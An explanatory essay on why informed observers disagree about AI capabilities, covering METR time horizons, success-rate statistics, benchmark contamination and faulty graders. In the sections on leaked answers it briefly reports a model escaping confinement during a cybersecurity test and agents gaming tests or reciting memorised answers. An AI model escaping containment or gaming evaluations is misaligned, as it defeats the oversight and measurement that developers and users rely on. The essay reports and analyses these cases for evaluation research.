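# Why informed observers disagree about what current AI systems can do

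## What it means to say that an AI system can do something

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) closely disagree about what current systems can do, as well as what later ones will do, even though they read much the same public material. For example, on 18 November 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its AI agents had finished, without human help, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR is best known for a chart of time horizons, which shows the length of software task that the best models complete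 about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. That length has been doubling every few months. On 21 November, the writer Ramez Naam declared such charts wrong in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), though he called the people at METR honest and did not accuse anyone of inventing numbers.

### How a test works

Most claims about AI ability start from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that testers use to compare models. In an interview with Filan (2026), *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the METR researcher David Rein described what usually happens to a benchmark. Models do badly at first, developers improve them, and eventually the best ones score 100%, or as close to it as errors in the questions allow. Researchers then call the benchmark saturated, and it no longer shows whether one good model is better than another.

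A language model on its own only produces text. To have it carry out tasks, testers wrap it in a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools such as a command line, records what it has done, and feeds back the result of each action so that it can choose the next. The model and scaffold together make an agent. A good model can fail because of a poor scaffold, so a report that a model failed applies only to the agent that was tested.

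*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests a new model. Staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, pick a scaffold that suits it and fix failures unrelated to ability. This search for the model's best performance is called elicitation. They then run the model six separate times on each task in a different, larger set, about a thousand runs in all. They cap the time and the number of tokens, the fragments of text in which models read and write. This cap is the inference budget, the computing that the model may spend on one task. Afterwards people and software look for runs in which the agent earned the score by a trick instead of doing the task, and check that the budget was large enough. If the elicitation was poor, the score comes out low, and readers cannot tell why from the score alone.

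Scores can also be too high. Contamination means that a benchmark's tasks or answers were in the model's training data, or that the agent can find them during the test, so a right answer may be remembered or copied. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper on time horizons, guarded against this by also testing agents on a small set of changes to METR's internal code. METR wrote in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that it expects benchmarks to be easier than real work even without contamination. Benchmark designers favour verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check (such as code with tests or a formal proof), and developers can cheaply train models on such tasks.

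A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. For its comparison across domains, METR used a stricter rule and kept only models whose time horizon was longer than that of every earlier model. The date matters because a person who last tried a frontier model eighteen months ago has an opinion about a different model from those at the frontier today.

A system's capability, as the term is used here, is what it can do under stated conditions, including its tools, its budget, the number of tries it gets and the amount of help it receives. This may differ from what the system usually does when someone types a request and takes the first answer.

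### Four questions inside "can it do X?"

When people ask whether an AI system can do X, they may be asking whether it has ever done X, how often it does X, at what cost and with how much help it does X, or whose definition of X applies.

The claim that a system has done something once is an existence claim. One verified case makes it true for good, and no pile of failures refutes it. A rate claim gives the share of cases in which the system succeeds, and a single case, good or bad, says next to nothing about it. The gap between the two can be very large. If an agent has a chance p of success on each try, and the tries are independent, then all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

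1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent succeeds on 30% of its attempts at a task, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. Someone who runs it ten times can therefore publish a success while someone who runs it once most likely sees a failure, without either of them misreporting anything.

The formula assumes that tries are independent, and real agents' tries are not. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, never succeeded on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on those remaining tasks. Its average success rate per try is then 50%, and with that average the formula gives a 99.9% chance of at least one success in ten tries. The true figure is about 67%, because retrying does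 not help on the tasks that the agent always fails. A user therefore cannot tell from a published average whether another try is worth the money.

A good result among several attempts is useful only if someone can identify it. METR reported an agent's best score across k runs when it compared agents with human experts on machine-learning research tasks. This makes sense when a program can score each run. If a person must read ten long reports to find the sound one, the reading cancels much of the benefit. Evidence that a system can succeed at least once is therefore most useful where checking is easy and failures do no harm, as in the search for a proof. The success rate matters more for a task like running a payroll, where failures do harm.

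Whether an AI system can do a task can depend on how much time, money and human help it gets. The same METR comparison set 71 attempts by 61 experts at seven research tasks against agents working under equivalent conditions. Every agent beat the humans with a two-hour budget, but the humans gained more from extra time, so the claim that AI does these tasks better than experts was true at two hours and less secure at longer budgets. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that AI researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, and few people who form a view of AI from a chat window have tried anything like that. OpenAI's 46% counts only tasks finished without human intervention. It excludes a task that an agent completed after a single hint, though the researcher who gave the hint may well feel that the agent did the job.

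How long a task takes depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues had people work on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times. By that ratio, a bug fix that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. The two could watch an agent fix that bug and disagree about whether it had done a serious piece of work. The kind of task matters as well. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates as 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The standard of success also matters, since METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when an automatic check decided.

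### The time horizon and its curve

METR's time horizon is an attempt to put very different tasks on one scale. The policy explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by foxphilip, describes the method in three steps. First, researchers time human experts on many tasks. Next, they estimate how a model's chance of success changes with the time the humans needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance equals a chosen value, usually 50% or 80%.

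Rein told Filan that the reason to measure tasks by how long they take people, rather than by how rare the necessary skill is, is that harder and harder exam questions miss something. Models could solve olympiad mathematics that very few people can solve, but still failed at errands a little harder than booking a flight. The time a task takes someone who already has the expertise might better reflect the number of steps an agent must string together. Filan worried that multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may each take a couple of minutes for a person who knows how, yet the equation is surely harder in some sense. Rein agreed that the question was central and called this part of the reasoning speculative.

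Time horizons are commonly misread in two ways. A 24-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works; agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that they complete. METR also counts only coherent pieces of work that could not be trivially divided among several people, so a thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task.

The curve itself is simple. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which one can rewrite as

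p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time that the task takes a skilled person, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of failure against success are (t/h)^b, so when t equals h, p is one half whatever b is. With b = 1, doubling a task's length doubles the odds of failure. That is a fair round value, since METR put the average slope on its own tasks at roughly 0.6 on a scale that counts doublings of length, which converts to a b of about 0.87.

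Solving the formula for t shows that an agent succeeds with probability q on tasks of length t = h × ((1 − q)/q)^(1/b). Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 24 hours and b = 1. Its horizon for 80% success is 6 hours, because (1 − q)/q is 1/4. For 99% success, the ratio is 1/99 and the horizon is about 15 minutes.

| Success rate | Horizon if b = 1 | Horizon if b = 0.87 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 hours | 24 hours |
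| 80% | 6 hours | just under 5 hours |
| 90% | 2 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 55 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 16 minutes | about 50 minutes |
| 99% | about 15 minutes | about 7 minutes |

Measurements support the 80% row. In the data of Kwa and colleagues, 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, and the curve gives a factor of 4 or 5. The 99% row extrapolates the curve beyond the data, and a small change in b halves the result. METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could greatly change the result.

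The 15-minute figure may also be too pessimistic. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR reported that then-current models succeeded almost 100% of the time on tasks under four minutes and less than 10% of the time on tasks over about four hours. A curve with a one-hour horizon, about the best at that date, and b = 1 gives 94% at four minutes and 20% at four hours. Actual success rates were higher on short tasks and lower on long ones. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Fifteen minutes falls within that range, where a task's length is a poor guide to whether an agent will complete it.

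Even the 50% horizon is a fitted number. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR assigned a horizon of 59 minutes. The model succeeded on about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours but on none of those lasting two to four hours, and those failures lowered the whole fitted curve. The human completion times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between one person's time and another's would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

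Suppose, though, that everyone accepts the curve with h = 24 hours and b = 1. One reader says that AI can now do jobs that take a skilled engineer three working days. Another says that AI fails at one-hour jobs one time in 25, and that no firm would let an employee with that record work unsupervised. Both have read the curve correctly. They disagree about how high the success rate must be before we say that AI "can" do a job. That depends on how much harm a failure would do and who would catch it, so more measurements of the same kind will not settle the disagreement.

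### Words, facts and what the facts represent

Some disputes about AI are about what words mean. In September 2026 OpenAI announced, in an earlier post also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. By "research intern" the company meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A professor who has supervised interns may expect an intern to notice when a task makes no sense, ask colleagues about it, and learn the project over the summer. That professor can deny that the system is a research intern while accepting every fact OpenAI reported about it. One way to identify such a dispute is to replace the word with its definition and see whether anyone still objects.

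Other disputes remain even then, because people believe different facts. They may disagree about whether the agent finished the task, whether it had already seen the answer, or how many runs the company threw away. Data could settle such questions, but outsiders often cannot get it. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal evidence at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broad conclusions, but readers have to decide how far to trust them without seeing most of that evidence.

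Access to the redacted evidence would not have ended the argument, however. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations, who had the documents, were quite unsure how to put it together. They were unsure what they could infer from a rise in some measured quantity about the pace of AI research, which is what people care about in this case.

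Lewis (2026) takes this point furthest in *General capability*. Saying that AI is improving exponentially, or that a new model is a big leap, requires a scale on which each added unit means the same amount of "better", just as each added degree Celsius means the same amount of "hotter". Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI capability, only measures of things related to it. Fithian's result is an example. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold rises and look the same on METR's chart. The chart is still useful, because a model with a much longer horizon is very probably better, but ten times the horizon does not imply ten times the capability.

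Naam's complaint is largely of this kind. Naam takes the charts as measures of benchmark performance and denies that this performance carries over to the messier work inside OpenAI and Google. METR's November update is relevant to that objection because it added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two tasks are too few to show how wide the gap is between checkable work and other work, or whether it is closing.

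## Leaked answers and faulty tests in benchmarks

Naam says models do better on the well-known charts than in other work. A model may do better on a benchmark because it has already seen the questions. Scores can also be too low, because many benchmarks have wrong answer keys or automatic checks that reject correct work. Some of the best-known tests have both leaked questions and faulty grading.

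### How answers reach a model

Developers train language models on text from much of the public internet, which includes many benchmarks and their solutions. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that this training data is often so large that developers cannot be entirely sure what it contains. Some benchmark makers put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can find and remove any page that contains it. This fails if a developer skips this step, or if someone reposts the questions without the string.

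Near-copies of test items are harder to filter out than exact copies. A developer can buy practice tasks that closely resemble a benchmark's, or generate them with another model, without using the test itself. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and uses "benchleaking" for cases where the test items themselves enter the training data. Benchmaxxing may teach a model something useful, but the score will still exaggerate how well the model handles other kinds of tasks.

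An agent with internet access may also find answers during the test. Chivers reported in Semafor that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped confinement during a cybersecurity test whose answers were freely available online. But looking things up is not always cheating. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved a research-level mathematics problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, allows models to look up papers. The problem's author had not known about the preprint, and a mathematician who found it would get credit for a good literature search.

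### What a leak does to a score

Suppose a model answers a share c of the items from memory, always correctly, and solves each remaining item with probability p. Its score is then

s = c + (1 − c)p

Suppose a model scores 80% on a test after leaked answers let it get 30% of the items right from memory. It must have solved 50 of every 70 remaining items, or about 71%, so the leak raised its score by only nine points. For its success rate on unseen items to be as low as 50%, 60% of the test would have to have leaked. Even if half of its correct answers came from memory, it would still have solved two thirds of the items it had not seen. A model can therefore be good at a task even when most of its score comes from memory.

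Outsiders rarely know c because developers seldom publish their training data. They can instead try to measure p with questions that cannot have been in that data.

### Fresh questions, new dates and private sets

GSM8K is a widely used benchmark of school mathematics problems. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote a new set of problems, GSM1k, to match it in style and difficulty, and tested the same models on both. Some families of models did worse on the new problems, while the scores of the best models of the time dropped little. The method depends on the two sets being equally hard, because a slightly harder new set would cause a drop that looks just like contamination.

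*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* applies a similar idea to coding agents. It repeats an experiment by Lo and Lo, who changed the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the benchmark DeepSWE and updated the checks to match. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3, scored 83.8% on the original tasks and 68.0% on the changed ones, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% and 62.5%. If the two sets were equally hard, the formula would give a c of about 0.49 for Kimi and 0.35 for DeepSeek. These figures are probably too high, because changing a task in an unfamiliar way can make it harder even for an agent that has never seen the original.

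The evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro is more direct. Terminal-Bench 4.0 checks agents' work with tests that the agents cannot see. On nine of 63 tasks, the model stated rules found only in these hidden tests while it worked, whereas Kimi K3 did so on one. An automatic judge counted these cases, and some may be good guesses. For example, the model listed the vocal ranges that one test required for a four-part chorale, which could also come from a music textbook. But Schaeffer and Räuker, who first reported the behaviour, also edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and the model kept following the old rule, which is hard to explain as guessing.

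The clearest leaks are in base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base some solved examples and one problem from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The model answered it, then wrote out the next four problems in the test's order with their reference solutions, reproducing the typo "examble". The researchers ran four base models on 20 benchmarks in this way, and counted an item as leaked only if the model's output matched the whole question and its reference answer. For ERNIE, 80.1% of GSM8K items leaked, compared with 0.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

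They then rescored the models with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. This rule is harsh, because a model that has memorised a problem may also be able to solve it. Dividing the rescored result by the share of items that did not leak gives ERNIE's accuracy on those items alone:

| Benchmark | Items leaked | Original score | Score with leaked items marked wrong | Accuracy on the other items |
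|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | about 100% |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | about 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |

So the 17.2% on GSM8K does not mean that ERNIE can solve only a sixth of school mathematics problems, and the 86% is not a clean measure of its ability either. If four fifths of a test was in the training data, the rest probably was too, and the strict matching rule would miss a slightly garbled copy. The experiment shows that ERNIE had seen the test, but only fresh problems would show how well it does on questions it has not seen.

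Testers can also compare a model's scores on items from before and after its training. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and models may have read about old flaws in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on the original benchmark but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI built from flaws from June to August 2026. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%. If the recent flaws were no harder than the old ones, Astra would have had to remember the answer to every old item it could not solve, so the recent flaws are probably harder as well. Astra's score on the new version is about seven times Sol's, a difference the original benchmark could not show because Astra had reached the maximum score.

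Private test sets keep some or all of the questions from developers. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of original mathematics problems, ranges from undergraduate level in its lower tiers to research level in Tier 4. OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it, while Epoch holds out the rest, so a leak should raise the score on OpenAI's part. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4 it solved 25% of OpenAI's 28 problems and 55% of the 20 held-out ones, the opposite of what a leak would produce. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant, and with so few problems a modest leak could go unnoticed.

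### Tests that fail correct work

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard measure of how well AI writes software. In each of its 500 tasks, the model gets a real bug report or feature request from an open-source project and must change the code so that it passes a set of tests the model cannot see. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older one and threw out the faulty ones. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same.

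OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The company picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In about a third of the 138, the tests required details that the task didn't mention. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that gives the function another name fails with an error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One task's tests cover three bugs, though its description mentions only one.

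That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If correct solutions could never pass them, a perfect programmer without inside knowledge would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

OpenAI found that three models had already seen some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that the project had added such a parameter around that version. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question the three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one task from a short hint, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and its fix from little more than the task's identifier. OpenAI did not say how many tasks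 the models had seen, so c cannot be calculated from these results.

Faulty tests can be added to the formula. If a share f of the tests rejects all correct work except a remembered answer, and leaks are equally common among sound and faulty tasks, the score is

s = c + (1 − c)(1 − f)p

For a score of 80%, this gives:

| Share answered from memory (c) | p if all tests are sound | p if 16% are faulty |
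|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 78% | 93% |
| 0.3 | 71% | 85% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 60% |

The same 80% could come from a model that solves nearly every fair task or from one that solves half of them. OpenAI concluded that further gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and milder leaks. (Whether code that passes its tests is good enough to use is a separate question.)

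Faulty benchmarks made frontier models look much weaker at physics than they were. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review six benchmarks on which models had scored poorly. The reviewers attributed only 19 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 308 apparent errors to the model. The rest came from wrong answer keys, badly posed questions and graders that marked correct answers wrong. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equal expression √6P/18.

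The corrected scores are much higher, but some are more convincing than others. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The reviewers checked only the questions that the model had failed every time, and dropped the flawed ones. Removing failed questions raises a score even if the passed questions have just as many flaws, so 78.7% may be somewhat too high. On CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, the reviewers checked all 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped only one. The model still rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grading method, which is better evidence that the original score was far too low.

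FrontierMath also contained faulty problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, the June revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Anyone who had cited the old scores as proof of what AI could not do in mathematics was relying partly on faulty problems.

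### Are high scores mostly memory?

Leaked answers are not enough to explain the top scores on the revised FrontierMath Tier 4. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, which is 40 of the 41 private problems. Before the revision, OpenAI could see 28 of the tier's problems and the other 20 were held out. Epoch then removed seven problems, so at least 13 of the held-out ones remained. Even if Astra had memorised every problem OpenAI could see, it must have solved at least 12 that OpenAI could not. Memory could explain more of the score only if OpenAI had gained access to further problems since. OpenAI also lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 87.8%, and Anthropic had no access to the private problems.

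High scores on new tests also count against the sceptic. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks at the first attempt in SRE-Bench, which OpenAI describes as a novel benchmark. The model must work out what a program does without seeing its source code. While working on the recent software flaws, Astra also found and used two that nobody had known about, so it cannot have remembered them.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five models on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. With one attempt and $300 per problem, Astra solved 3% and the other four models solved none. But Bloom had picked the problems that seemed hardest and most interesting among those still open, and the models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language a computer can check, so a model with a correct argument could still fail. The contrast with 97.6%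 is therefore better evidence of how hard these problems are than of memorised answers. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had been solved, some by people or AI systems outside Epoch's tests, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

Even when AI systems are tested on open problems, however, people can disagree about what counts as memory. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a solution to an open problem may combine known techniques in a new order, and that experts can take a long time to decide whether it contains a significant new idea. Someone who calls any use of known techniques "memory" will not be persuaded by a score on unseen problems, and would have to call much published mathematics "memory" too.

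The sceptic has a stronger case with public coding tests and some of the models that do well on them. Kimi K3's coding scores were similar to GPT-5.6's, but LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that it performed only about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.6 on nearly all of the company's biology benchmarks. Kimi K3 also kept referring to a "grader", even when there was none. The gap in scores is weak evidence by itself, because a model can simply be better at coding than at biology, but the references to a grader suggest that Kimi K3 was trained heavily for tests. It is reasonable to suspect that a high score on an old public benchmark reflects memorised answers until someone reports a result on fresh questions.

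### Rankings and scores

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Researchers put their test sets online and tuned their models against them for years. This was unsound in statistical theory, but the field advanced anyway. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt attributes this to the model rankings, which stayed reliable even though the scores did not. When researchers built ImageNot, an image test designed to be as different as possible from ImageNet, and retrained the main ImageNet-era models on it, the models ranked in the same order. Their accuracy did not carry over from one dataset to another, even when the two were similar.

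The formula with f shows when to expect this. A faulty test that rejects every model's correct work lowers all scores by the same factor and doesn't change their order. In the physics audit, the three frontier models kept their order on all three expert-written benchmarks, though their scores rose by between 24 and 55 points. The website Digital Applied (2026) reports a similar finding by Epoch AI about the FrontierMath revision. But a fault can affect some models more than others. On PHYBench, whose grader often rejected equivalent formulas, GPT-5.6 Sol went from last of the three to first, perhaps because it wrote its answers in forms that the grader handled badly.

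Leaks are a greater threat to rankings because c differs from model to model. Hardt argues that language model rankings have lost the old stability for this reason. Nobody outside a company can control what its model saw in training, and a worse model may rank higher because its training prepared it better for the test. The proposed remedy is to give every model the same training on the task before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, report that benchmarks with contradictory rankings agreed much better after this step. Testers must be able to train the models further, which companies do not always allow for their best ones.

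Even if benchmarks ranked models perfectly, much of the public disagreement would remain. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo describes a policy researcher who calls benchmarks broken because a score is little evidence of whether a system is fit for use, and a machine-learning researcher who replies that benchmarks have guided a decade of progress. Koyejo thinks both are right, but about different uses of the same score. A developer choosing between two training methods only needs to know which model is better, but a hospital deciding whether to let a model read scans needs to know how often it will be wrong, because even the better of two models may be wrong too often.

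## Time-horizon measurements and what they leave out

METR states its time horizon in hours of skilled human work, a unit that outsiders understand. A hospital, for example, can't learn much about a model's reliability from a percentage score on a test whose difficulty it doesn't know. The familiar unit has helped make the time horizon one of the most quoted numbers in arguments about AI. Transformer's article *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who wrote that many people first encountered the case that AI matters through METR's chart.

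### How METR builds the chart

METR put together 170 tasks for the original chart, all scored by a program. HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning problems that take people between one minute and about 30 hours, supplied 97 of them. Another seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that each take an expert about eight hours. METR wrote the other 66, which take between one and 30 seconds, because the earliest models failed at everything longer. One three-second task is to pick the shell script from a list of four files. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and a 56-minute one is to work out from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, then write a program that applies them.

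METR then measured how long the tasks take people. Professionals with about five years' experience on average did the longer tasks, working in the same computing environment as the agents. On HCAST, they earned bonuses for finishing and for being faster than others. METR's own staff did the very short tasks. Together, they made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long. If nobody had succeeded, METR's researchers estimated the time. RE-Bench tasks have no defined end point, so METR gave them all a length of eight hours and required an agent to match the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

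Each agent tried each task about eight times. METR converted every result to a success or a failure, so an agent that got most of the way through a hard task usually received no credit. METR also gave similar tasks less weight by dividing each task's weight by the square root of the size of its group, so nine versions of a crossword puzzle count as much as three unrelated tasks.

The last steps are to fit the success curve described earlier, read off the length at which it crosses 50%, and plot that length against the model's release date. The chart's vertical axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means that horizons keep doubling in the same amount of time:

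h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/T)

Here h₀ is the horizon at the starting date, t is the time since then, and T is the doubling time. METR's first estimate of T was 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days.

### From one hour to 27 hours

In March 2025 the best model on the chart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. By August GPT-5 had reached 2 hours 17 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes late in the year, but a commenter on *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that METR's 95% interval for this model ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, METR gave an interval of 5 to 66 hours in early 2026. The upper end is 13 times the lower end, a difference of 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the pace METR was then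 measuring.

The intervals were this wide because few tasks were left that the models failed. Tasks about as long as a model's horizon give the most precise estimate of it, and the original set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. In January 2026 METR (2026) raised that number to 31, in a set of 228, and the intervals narrowed, but the models kept improving.

In March, METR (2026) warned in a note on its modelling assumptions that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. It had just corrected one such choice, a mathematical penalty on steep curves that had made all the fitted curves slightly too shallow. This tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones (METR, 2026). The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In April, Lee (2026) wrote in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon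 be obsolete. According to Fithian, the last model on it was Claude Mythos, in May.

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported results on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the original seven months. The post *METR Time Horizons* had already put the pace at about tenfold a year after METR's January update, so this does not show that progress sped up further during 2026. Estimates for short periods also vary a lot. METR's original paper estimated a doubling time of 104 days from 2024 models, while ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated around 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

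### Are the tasks like real work?

METR chose tasks that a program can score, and Naam argues that this tends to exclude messy work, for which records from OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons. Tasks that are easy to check are also the easiest to train for. When Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in AI progress, the three measures that showed one mostly covered programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

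To measure how messiness affects performance, METR rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of it, such as whether a task involves a novel situation, depends on a limited resource or requires coordination in real time, and gave one point for each. Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict, and each extra point lowered their success rate by roughly 8%. But messiness did not appear to slow the agents' improvement. When METR split the tasks into a messier and a tidier group, success on tasks shorter than an hour had risen by 40 percentage points in both groups over about two years.

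That answers the objection only for moderately messy tasks. The tasks' average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The original data cannot show how well agents would do on tasks that messy, or how fast they would improve. Newsroom America reported that models were weaker on the judgement tasks in METR's November update than at coding.

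Developers can also train specifically for METR's tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the HCAST paper describes the topic of every task, and that most of those lasting between 1.5 and 3.5 hours are hacking contests or machine-learning problems. AI companies want their models to be good at both anyway. Only 14 of the original tasks took between one and four hours, the range in which the best models' horizons fell for most of 2025, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. The post does not accuse any company of deliberately training for the tasks.

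METR keeps the contents of most tasks private, which makes it harder for a model to memorise the answers. A developer can still buy practice problems of the same kind, however. Using only the fully private tasks leaves so few long tasks that the error bars become very wide.

Defenders of the chart also reply that METR found similar growth on benchmarks in other fields. In a discussion of the article at Transformer, its writer objected that many of those benchmarks rely on guessed task times and that the leading companies train hard for all of them. This is a good objection, because if developers train for every benchmark in the comparison, similar growth shows that training works in many fields where checking is easy, but leaves open how fast models improve at work that nobody trains them for.

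### Are the hours right?

Every horizon depends on how long people took to do the tasks, and METR timed few people. Fithian says a typical task in the set of 228 had about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate. Better timing would take a lot of work. Having two people do each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than METR's whole original exercise.

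On 29 November 2026 ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis on LessWrong that tested how much this matters. METR treats each task's human time as exact, while the reanalysis treated it as uncertain and carried the uncertainty through to the horizons and the doubling time. This widened the confidence intervals around the horizons by 14%. If the human times for the new tasks could also be systematically off by the factor of 2.3 mentioned earlier, the reported 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

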